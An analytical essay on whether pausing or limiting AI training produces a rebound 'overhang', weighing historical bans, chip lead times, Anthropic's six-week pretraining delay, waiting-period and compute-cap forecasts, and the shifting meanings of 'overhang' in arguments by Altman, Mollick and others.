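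The example fits the critics' argument in one respect, because engines improved while the record stayed the same. But record-breaking cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so the engines would have improved anyway. AI companies buy a large share of advanced chips, so a ban on AI would be more likely to slow progress in chips too.

The graph for optical cables looks even more like a rebound, but the pause had a technical cause. The next generation of cables needed three changes to work together, and engineers took longer than usual to manage all three, so the case provides little evidence about bans. Prohibition in the United States was a real ban. It lasted 13 years, during which manufacturing improved a great deal, and ended completely in 1933. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, but the search found no usable figures on the cost of making alcohol,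 so it is unclear whether producers had a backlog of improvements.

The researcher suggested several reasons why rebounds are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with strict rules. Investors and skilled people leave a field that might stay illegal, and the people return more slowly than the money. Makers of chips or other inputs also lose a customer. Supporters of nuclear power don't seem to expect a rebound in their field either. Some hope that looser regulation could make American reactors ten times cheaper to build, but that would only return costs to their 1960s level. If costs had kept falling at that decade's rate, reactors would now be about a million times cheaper than they are.

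A reader offered navies as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 nearly stopped the construction of battleships until it lapsed in 1936, while aircraft kept improving. The United States then expanded its fleet of aircraft carriers about eightfold during the Second World War, by the reader's count, which treats a small escort carrier as 30 percent of a full-sized one. The researcher found a possible rebound in the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in those of the other great powers. The tonnage data had errors of up to a factor of ten. Another participant pointed out that America would have built many ships in any war with Japan, even without the treaty.

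That objection seems right, so the navies are poor evidence of stored-up progress. They may still be a fair guide to how an AI ban would end. If governments dropped the ban because of a military threat, they would probably increase spending at the same time, and progress could be very fast even if little had been stored up.

The search is weaker evidence than "several hundred graphs" suggests, because outside events had stopped only a few of these technologies, and only those graphs can show what happens after a pause. The search does show that rebounds are uncommon in the history of technology, but it provides little evidence about how often they follow a ban.

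### Whether a pause also slows its inputs

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an August 2023 essay, argues that a pause would reduce demand for almost everything AI progress needs. Chipmakers would spend less on research and new factories, AI companies would invest less in research and tools, and fewer people would enter the field. Many steps also have to happen in order, so working through the backlog after a pause might take nearly as long as doing the same work without one. The essay cites the chip shortage of the time, arguing that if chipmakers were cautious about expanding during a boom, they would be unlikely to expand faster after losing some of their best customers.

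Readers disagreed about how much demand would fall. One said that Nvidia also sells chips for games, and that companies would want more chips to run existing models even if nobody trained a larger one. Another thought many people would choose other careers only if a pause lasted at least five years and the public expected it to continue. A third expected a ban on only the largest training runs to leave about 90 percent of the overhang problem, because all other research would continue.

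The readers' case has become stronger since then. Final training runs use only a small share of research computing, so a ban on the largest runs would remove little demand for chips at first. And while chips are scarce, losing some customers would shorten the waiting list for chips before it reduced production.

Judging by Anthropic's spending in 2025, a ban on all AI research would remove more than half of a similar company's demand for chips. It would also remove investors' main reason to finance more. A narrower ban would let more methods and chips accumulate, so progress would be faster after it ended and developers could recover much more of what they had lost.

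### A 32,000-fold increase in three years

One reader of the essay estimated how much bigger a training run could be after a three-year pause. The reader assumed that Nvidia would release three generations of graphics cards in that time, each four times as fast as the last, so that the same money would buy 4³ = 64 times as much computing. Methods have historically improved faster than hardware, so the reader added another factor of 64. Finally, developers would double their spending each year, for a factor of 8:

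64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768

The result depends heavily on the first assumption. Nvidia has released new generations of these cards about two years apart. At that pace, a fourfold gain per generation gives 4^1.5 = 8 times as much computing after three years. The reader based the methods figure on the hardware figure, so that factor also falls to 8, and the total drops to 512.

The estimate also has to be compared with what would have happened without a pause. Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about fivefold a year. If better methods multiply that by another factor of three, as Aschenbrenner assumed, the combined growth is 15-fold a year, or 3,375-fold over three years. The last column of the table converts each total into years of progress at that rate.

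| Assumptions for a three-year pause | Hardware | Methods | Spending | Total | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's | 64 | 64 | 8 | 32,768 | 3.8 |
| One fourfold generation every two years | 8 | 8 | 8 | 512 | 2.3 |
| The same, with constant spending | 8 | 8 | 1 | 64 | 1.5 |
| Hardware doubling every 2.5 years, methods tripling yearly, constant spending | 2.3 | 27 | 1 | 62 | 1.5 |

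On the reader's figures, developers would have 3.8 years of progress available at the end of a three-year pause, which can't be right unless pausing makes the inputs grow faster. The other rows imply that developers could recover between half and three quarters of the progress they had lost. That would still be a large jump if it happened at once, but the three-year pause would permanently delay AI by between eight months and a year and a half.

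The essay objects to the spending factor in particular, which assumes that companies would be willing to pay twice as much each year for something the law forbids. It also asks what would happen if the pause lasted ten years.

### How long it takes to get the chips

Even if developers had the money, they might not be able to spend it quickly. Epoch AI estimated how long a company has to wait for computing hardware at different levels of investment.

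| What the company has to do | Investment | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre and its power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

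As a rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year, though Epoch thinks the effect could be only half as large. Some projects go much faster. The first phase of xAI's Colossus took 122 days, whereas a data centre of that size normally takes one to two years.

These waiting times limit the rebound only if developers stop building during the pause. Suppose a five-year ban on training sets a company back by five years of progress. If it kept building data centres to serve its customers, it might switch enough chips to training to reach where it would have been without the ban in six months, progressing at 11 times the usual pace. If it cancelled its data centres and needs two and a half years to build new ones, catching up takes at least that long, so its average pace is at most three times the usual one.

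A government could therefore learn a lot about the likely rebound by tracking data centres under construction during the ban. It could also limit the rebound by restricting new data centres, but that would make AI more expensive for the people who already use it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's postponement of a training run is a recent example of a pause, though far shorter than any proposed ban. Amodei moved the start of pretraining from November 2026 to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas,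 2026) reports that the company has also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to work such as alignment. Amodei may extend the delay if safety and security haven't improved enough by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that in the group's model the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. If progress had stopped and then resumed at the old rate, the delay would have been at least 42 days, so the forecast implies that Anthropic recovers about 94 percent of the lost time.

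The number is so small mainly because research continues while the training run is paused. The group's model defines milestones partly by "effective compute" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for how efficient the methods are. If Anthropic finds a better method in December, it can still use it in January. In the meantime, it can probably also use some of the idle chips for experiments.

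During the six-week delay, Anthropic loses only the extra help a better model would have given, because its existing models keep helping. That help is already large. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR that the company is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. If the new model would have made research 6 percent faster (an invented figure), six weeks without it would set research back by 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days.

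This is catch-up in the sense of Stein-Perlman's first model, but progress wouldn't look unusually fast. Only Anthropic's newest model is late, and its research hardly falls behind, so it has little to make up. If the length of tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, six weeks of progress increases it by about 30 percent, and nobody would notice a jump of that size.

The forecast also isn't evidence that catch-up happens, because any model that assumes better methods accumulate during a delay and work fully afterwards will predict catch-up after a short delay. If the January run went badly because Anthropic had skipped a useful step in November, the delay could set back progress much more than forecast. Anthropic could check by recording what it expected from the November run and comparing that with the result.

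Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's estimate could still be right, because a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model can set back the company's much more powerful later models by only a few days. If so, Anthropic loses less of its lead than Amodei's comparison suggests, and society also gains less time.

A five-year ban would probably allow much less recovery than a six-week pause, which is too short for investors to leave, students to choose other careers or suppliers to cancel factories.

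### Limits that slow the research itself

Forecasts from the same group's models suggest that other limits would delay AI far more than postponing one training run would. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) modelled both waits in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ASI (artificial superintelligence) is AI far beyond human ability. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of its computing that a company can use to make AI more capable.

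| Limit | Forecast delay |
|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by 6 weeks | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | 37 days to superintelligence |
| Wait 60 days | 126 days to superintelligence |
| Cap research on capabilities at 15 percent of computing from January 2027 | About a year to a runaway loop of AI improving AI |

The milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The forecasts also come from related models and would share any mistake in them. The pattern still makes sense, because a waiting period applies to every new model and so slows each round of AI speeding up AI research, while the cap reduces the experiments themselves. Gould and Bostock consider even 126 days short because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

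Nearly every limit on AI development lets something build up that could speed progress later. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses this in response to a suggestion by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers agree not to go below a common perplexity limit until they can understand and monitor AI better. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Under such a limit, companies would still have a reason to look for better training methods, and the unused methods would accumulate. Someone could steal them, or a company that broke the agreement could use them all at once. A cap on research computing leaves chips that a company can switch back to research, and a waiting period leaves finished models that researchers aren't yet allowed to use.

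annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, prefers a wait before using a model to a wait before training the next one, partly because delayed training leads to an "algorithmic overhang" of unused methods. A short wait before use does seem easier to control, since each finished model is at most a few months ahead of the one in use. A cap on training could let methods accumulate for years. Larsen and colleagues support the perplexity limit anyway, but would prefer to limit the search for better training methods too.

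### When a rebound costs more than the pause gains

If progress speeds up after a pause, the pause is less useful but not necessarily harmful. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that critics often don't make clear which they are claiming. To show harm, a critic has to argue that the most valuable safety research needs models close to the dangerous level, and that the rebound would leave less time for that research than steady progress would have.

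Suppose that without a ban, AI would become dangerous in three years, and alignment researchers would learn most from the stronger models of the last two years. Governments ban large training runs for five years, and developers then take six months to reach the level they would have reached without the ban. AI becomes dangerous about three months after the ban ends, which is about 27 months later than it otherwise would have. Researchers gain 49 months with weaker models but lose 22 of their 24 months with stronger ones. The ban helps them if a month with stronger models is worth less than about 2.25 months with weaker ones.

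If catching up takes two years, the researchers lose only 17 months with strong models, and the ban helps as long as a month with strong models is worth less than three months with weak ones. If AI would have become dangerous only after seven years, a five-year ban followed by full catch-up in six months wouldn't change when it became dangerous. Researchers would lose about five months with models from the last two years before that date, and most of their chance to study the models that would have been built during the ban.

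A ban would also give governments time to write laws, companies time to improve their security, and countries time to negotiate. Most of this work doesn't require stronger models. Larsen and colleagues add that developers may never use the overhang all at once, because a limit could stay in place or be lifted gradually.

The value of a month of alignment research with strong models is the hardest part to estimate. Researchers could get some evidence by taking alignment methods that others developed on weak models and testing them, unchanged, on much stronger ones. Years spent on weak models would be worth a good deal if most of the methods worked. If most failed, the critics would have a much stronger case against any pause that ends abruptly.

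## Arguments in which "overhang" changes meaning

The critics of a pause in training use "overhang" to mean the training compute overhang throughout their argument, so anyone who disagrees can check each step. Some other arguments about overhangs are harder to check because the evidence concerns one gap or group of people and the conclusion concerns another. The conclusion may still be true, but it needs an extra premise that people rarely state.

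### From unused ability to sudden effects

One argument for a sudden change starts from the use gap:

1. Models can already do far more than people have them do.
2. This unused ability is an overhang.
3. An overhang comes down all at once when its barrier goes.
4. AI's effects will therefore arrive suddenly.

The meaning of "overhang" shifts between steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is about a use gap, whereas step 3 is true only of gaps that close quickly. The everyday sense of the word makes this shift easy to miss, because an overhang of snow can come down all at once. Second Thoughts compares the world just before the Web to "a boulder perched at the edge of a cliff". The image fits the Web fairly well, since the computers, modems and telephone lines were already in place, but it doesn't fit a hospital that still has to link its records and retrain its staff before AI can help much.

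David Timis's *The Capability Overhang*, an April 2026 commentary for the Global Governance Institute, treats a delay and a gap as one idea. It starts with the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Timis says organisations took another fifteen years to catch up with the technology. He describes a similar but faster phenomenon today, which he calls the "capability overhang", in which models can carry out complex tasks but businesses, schools and regulators lack the safeguards and plans to use them.

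If the comparison with Solow's computers is right, it counts against step 3. Firms gained productivity bit by bit as they changed how they worked, and did not have fifteen years of extra productivity stored up in 1987. AI would also bring gradual gains, only sooner.

Timis does not predict a sudden release. He cites research from the Forecasting Research Institute that gives a 14 percent chance of an extremely rapid acceleration, in which AI's abilities outpace human adaptation and destabilise the economy. In that scenario the gap opens quickly because models improve so fast, but that is not evidence that it would close quickly. Timis expects the overhang's main effect on jobs to be slow. If firms give junior work to AI and stop hiring beginners, they will run short of senior lawyers and accountants perhaps ten or fifteen years later, when those beginners would have reached senior posts.

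Step 4 follows only if everything else the effects require is already in place or someone can supply it quickly. This is sometimes true. For example, if a browser company put a much better translation model behind a button that people already press, millions of them could read foreign websites more easily the same week. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that effects will arrive suddenly wherever users are waiting for a single quick change. We can't infer how common such cases are from the size of the use gap.

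### Altman's case for building AI soon

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, sorts possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the takeoff after it is slow or fast. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. According to the text in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he preferred short timelines because they seemed to make coordination easier and would probably leave "less of a compute overhang", which would slow the takeoff.

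The essay also argues for gradual release. If OpenAI deploys each stronger system in turn, people and institutions can learn its strengths and weaknesses, and lawmakers can write rules while the stakes are fairly low. Altman added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which makes it hard to plan without experience of real systems. Releasing weaker versions first also reduces the risk that humanity will have only one chance to get things right.

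Altman doesn't combine the two cases into a formal argument, but a reader could easily do so:

1. A smaller compute overhang leads to a slower takeoff.
2. If developers build AGI sooner, the compute overhang will be smaller.
3. If developers release models early, society can adjust gradually.
4. It is therefore safer to build and release powerful AI soon.

Steps 1 and 2 are about chips, but step 3 is about the release gap. Early release narrows that gap by definition. It probably narrows the elicitation gap too, because millions of users try things that testers never thought of. It widens the use gap at first, because the available models improve before people change how they use them. But early release does little to use up spare chips in the long run, because developers can buy more with the money a popular product earns. One reader thought that ChatGPT's release had greatly intensified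 the race between developers, which shortened timelines but made coordination worse.

Step 2 puzzled another reader, who reasoned that developers in 2023 could still enlarge their training runs a great deal, so the compute overhang would have been large if AGI had arrived very soon. That is correct if "compute overhang" means the training compute overhang.

A third reader interpreted Altman more charitably, arguing that he meant the hardware overhang and was right that it grows during a halt. If everyone stopped working on AGI for ten years, chips would improve so much that an AGI built afterwards might run on a small cluster of computers or even a laptop. Better algorithms would add to the effect, and small groups could then build dangerous systems.

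The puzzled reader accepted that the argument makes sense this way but still found the terminology confusing. A "ten-year timeline" can mean ten years of continuous work, or ten years without any research followed by a quick success. The charitable interpretation fits the second case much better. In the first case, AGI may take ten years because it needs far more computing power than anyone has today, and there may be little to spare when it arrives. Altman's claim is also true if "overhang" means the "post-AGI" overhang, the room for improvement in the first AGI's own design.

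Even on the charitable reading, step 2 holds only if hurrying doesn't itself increase the supply of chips. In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to make more chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, an article from the same month, notes that even 1 percent of this sum would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. A comment on the article quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that OpenAI can't credibly cite the danger of an overhang as its reason to hurry while also raising investment in hardware by orders of magnitude.

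Suppose the world has 10 million suitable chips and one copy of the first AGI needs 1,000 of them. After a ten-year halt, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing if hardware kept improving at its 2006 to 2021 rate.

| Invented case | Suitable chips | Chips per copy | Copies that could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI now | 10 million | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| AGI after a ten-year halt, with each chip 16 times as powerful | 10 million | 62.5 | 160,000 |
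| AGI now, after a tenfold expansion of data centres | 100 million | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Developers avoid a 16-fold increase in the overhang by hurrying, but building ten times as many data centres in order to hurry brings most of that increase back.

In LessWrong's discussion of *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a participant who works on AI chips defended Altman's chip plan. The participant imagined investors ignoring AI for twenty years while the cost of computing halved every two or three years. Computing would then be 256 times cheaper, so an amount that originally cost $7 trillion would cost about $27 billion, and somebody would eventually train a very powerful system almost by accident. If companies instead put every new chip straight into an AI cluster, developers would see what larger models do as they build them and might spot dangers early. The participant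 also said that chips built for today's models might not be able to run an AI with a very different design.

Another participant replied that this was the wrong comparison. OpenAI already existed and was doing well, so the choice was between a successful OpenAI with a vast chip programme and one without.

The reply seems right about the hardware overhang. Busy chips still count towards it, because their owner can divert them to running a new model. The point about specialised chips would matter much more if the first dangerous AI had an unfamiliar design than if it were a larger version of current models. The article's author later commented that OpenAI had secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025, so the question is no longer hypothetical.

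Altman has since supported a slowdown. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him agreeing with Amodei in September 2026 that "we need to pace the frontier". On 30 November, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), he called for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. These limits could rise as confidence in safety grows. This is only a partial reversal, because in the 2023 essay he already expected developers to slow down together at critical moments and suggested that the most advanced projects might agree to limit the growth of training compute. But if data centres keep growing under such a limit, the training compute overhang grows with them.

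It is still true that gradual release gives society time to adjust to each model, and that an earlier AGI will have fewer spare chips to run on if the supply of chips grows at the same rate whatever AI developers do. But neither conclusion shows that hurrying is safer.

A reply to the 2023 essay quotes a better argument, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which doesn't need the word "overhang". If faster progress takes away a year now but adds half a year later, when AI is more advanced and safety work is twice as valuable, the loss and the gain cancel out. Someone who thinks the later time is worth more than twice as much should favour faster progress. Christiano thought that faster progress had probably stopped being beneficial around the time of GPT-3.

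### From the average firm to every actor

The argument "Adoption is slow, so there will be no jump" is almost the reverse of the first one, and it may persuade people who have read about electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will take decades to transform the economy supports the premise. But their prediction is for the economy as a whole, so it doesn't show that there will be no jump for anyone in it.

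The argument is that most organisations take years to change how they work, that AI has effects only where somebody uses it, and that its effects therefore can't arrive suddenly. Both premises are true, but the conclusion would follow only if all organisations were that slow. Osborne's comparison of ChatGPT subscribers showed that an average can hide a wide spread even among people who pay for the same product.

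In mathematics, one person adopting the technology can settle a question for everyone. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased model, which settled the question for all mathematicians, including those who had never used a chatbot.

AI research could follow the same pattern. Lifland forecasts that if developers waited 60 to 90 days before using each new model for research, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all office work three and a half to five months later. Both forecasts depend mainly on how a few developers use their own models, not on how quickly other firms adopt them.

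A defender of the argument can rightly reply that both milestones are about capability. An AI that can do nearly all office work has no effect on an office until somebody there uses it. So "jump" can change meaning too, from a sudden rise in what AI can do to a sudden rise in its effects. Slow adoption is strong evidence against a sudden rise in national productivity but very weak evidence against a sudden rise in capability.

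The missing premise is that the effect requires many organisations to change. Changes in wages and national output usually do, but proving a theorem or carrying out a cyberattack does not. The argument therefore supports only the forecast that effects which depend on most firms reorganising won't arrive suddenly, unless AI becomes good enough to do much of the reorganising itself.

### What exactly slows down

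In the 2024 discussion of Altman's chip plans, one participant wrote that a ban on large training runs would inevitably lead to rapid catch-up afterwards, and later concluded that Altman's plan made a slow takeoff more likely. Another participant asked what a ban on training had to do with chip factories, which were the subject of the article. The unstated argument seems to have been roughly this:

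1. Banning large training runs creates an overhang.
2. So slowing AI creates an overhang.
3. Building fewer chip factories would slow AI.
4. So building fewer chip factories would create an overhang.

Step 2 leaves out what the ban slows. A ban on training lets chips pile up, whereas building fewer factories leaves fewer chips to pile up. The conclusion is therefore nearly the opposite of the truth for the hardware overhang.

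People also make the reverse claim, that a slowdown would reduce overhangs. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Thompson replied in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that Amodei's concern for safety is probably sincere, but that a slowdown would also suit the leading AI companies commercially, because it would reduce several overhangs that formed when their models improved so fast.

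Thompson and the critics of a pause can both be right, because the same slowdown can shrink one overhang and create another. Suppose available models can do 16-hour tasks but people give them 4-hour tasks, and the length of the tasks people give them doubles every six months, reaching 16 hours in a year. If capability doubles every four months, it will reach 128 hours in that year, and the ratio of capability to use will grow from 4 to 8. If a slowdown stretches capability's doubling time to a year, capability will reach only 32 hours, and the ratio will fall to 2. Now suppose that chips and money would have let the largest training run grow fivefold during the year, but the slowdown held it to a doubling. Developers could then quickly make it 2.5 times as large.

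Slowing one step on the way from chips to economic effects usually widens the gap just before that step, if the earlier steps continue, and narrows the gap just after it.

| What slows down | Gap likely to widen | Gap likely to narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of data centres | None of those defined here | Hardware overhang and training compute overhang |
| The largest training runs | Training compute overhang | Release gap and use gap |
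| Release of finished models | Release gap | Use gap |
| Adoption by customers | Use gap | None directly |

The rule has exceptions. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) expect slower construction to let developers concentrate on useful applications, which would narrow the use gap. They cite the research firm Gartner's estimate that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. But if chips remain as scarce as they were in 2026, fewer data centres could also make AI more expensive and discourage its use. The effect on the use gap then depends on whether customers mainly lack good applications or cheap computing.

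Whether "slowing AI creates an overhang" is true depends on which step slows down and which steps continue. Only the version about training is correct. If governments limit large training runs while chips and methods keep improving, the training compute overhang will grow. Whether that leads to rapid catch-up depends on how the limit ends and how much of the lost progress developers can recover.

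### Whether to keep the word

Stein-Perlman's advice to avoid "compute overhang" or define it every time would have helped Altman's readers, who couldn't agree on what he meant. One assumed Altman shared their definition, then became unsure. But people who dropped the word "overhang" altogether would still have to translate it when reading the large amount of existing work that uses it. They would probably also need a replacement, and "latent ability" and "untapped potential" are no clearer about what is ahead of what.

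A single definition would be better if people followed it, but nobody can make them. OpenAI used three definitions within four days. Quantium, a consultancy, tells business readers in *Your AI can do more than your organisation knows how to ask* that "capability overhang" is the industry's name for the gap between what AI can deliver and what companies deploy. Jack Clark used the same phrase in 2023 for abilities that nobody had yet found. Neither use is a mistake, and if a committee chose one, thousands of pages would still use the other.

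There is a serious case for keeping one general meaning instead. In nearly every use of "overhang", one thing has advanced further than another that limits it. Chips can be ahead of software, and a developer can have finished models it isn't yet willing to release. A general term helps people notice that removing one bottleneck often moves the gap to the next one. If a developer uses its spare chips to train a better model, the training compute overhang shrinks and the release gap grows. Releasing the model then closes the release gap and widens the use gap.

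The general meaning fits some uses badly. Osborne uses "overhang" for the gap between keen users of AI and everybody else, but the keen users aren't waiting for anyone. The general meaning is also too vague to support advice about what to do. One participant in the chip discussion reasoned that if a compute overhang is dangerous, an overhang in chip factories or nanotechnology must be dangerous too, so the world would be safer if people pushed every technology forward at once.

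Another participant answered with two thought experiments. If everyone on Earth hibernated for twenty years, then carried on, AI would arrive later but takeoff would happen at the same speed, because nothing would have built up in the meantime. If instead the next century of technical progress all happened tonight, powerful AI would exist tomorrow, after a takeoff lasting one day. So neither speeding up progress nor slowing it down is safer in general. Anyone who wants a slow takeoff has to identify the bottleneck holding back dangerous AI and avoid relieving it too quickly. The first participant conceded that the idea of an "everything overhang" had perhaps gone too far.

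The most practical remedy is to name both ends of the gap each time. "Chips ahead of training runs" takes only five words and would have prevented the confusion over chip factories. Naming both ends would not have prevented the first and third arguments. Even when told that "ability is ahead of use", people can still wrongly conclude that effects will be sudden, or that slow adoption rules out a jump. To avoid those mistakes, they also need to know what keeps the gap open and who can close it.

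### Four questions about one claim

Four questions cover what a reader needs to know about any claimed overhang:

1. What is ahead of what?
2. In which unit?
3. Behind which barrier?
4. Who can close the gap, and how fast?

In September, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, argued in *The Overhang* (2026) that people barely used the abilities of existing models and often didn't understand them well. He calls the gap between what models can do and what almost anyone does with them the "capability overhang", and gives examples from his own projects.

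By this definition, available models are ahead of users, so Mollick means a use gap. But people may leave an ability unused because they know about it and don't bother, or because they don't know it exists, and one of his examples is of the second kind. He asked GPT-6 Astra for a trailer for his new book, and it built an animated scene in Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program that he hadn't known it could operate. OpenAI's testers may have known for months, however. To call this an elicitation gap, one would have to show that ordinary tests had missed the ability.

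Mollick measures AI's ability in weeks of human work. In one project, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reconstructed the writer Umberto Eco's library in 3D from videos, photographs and catalogues, which Mollick estimates would have taken people weeks. Fable identified about 5,000 books for 27,000 places on the shelves, and marked each one as certain, a guess or unknown. The result is impressive, but whether it counts as weeks of finished work depends on if the customer wanted an attractive 3D model or a complete catalogue. Mollick gives no comparable figure for what other people do with AI, so his examples can't show how large the gap is between what AI can do and how people use it.

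Mollick thinks the barrier is that most people don't bring their own advantages to the work, such as deep knowledge of a subject, wide general knowledge, taste and initiative. With his trailer, for example, he noticed within seconds that the first version was more ominous than the book, rejected one of its jokes and asked for a new version. His view agrees with Anthropic's finding that experts get more from Claude Code than novices do. It also makes the gap harder to define. If a good result needs an expert's judgement, part of the ability he attributes to the models is that of a model and an expert together, which a novice with the same subscription doesn't have.

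How fast the gap can close therefore depends on the person. An expert with an idea could start immediately. Cost may not be an obstacle, since Mollick's projects used only a fraction of his subscription's token budget. An employer could buy subscriptions for 5,000 people in a day but couldn't give them ten years' experience in their subject. Some people could improve suddenly while most improve slowly, and Mollick doesn't claim otherwise.

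With the questions answered, his claim becomes more modest and easier to test: in September 2026, people who knew a subject well could use available models for projects that would otherwise have taken weeks, but few did. Researchers could test the first part by giving experts and novices the same models and projects, then having judges grade the results without knowing which group produced them. To test the second part, they would need to survey what experts ask AI to do.
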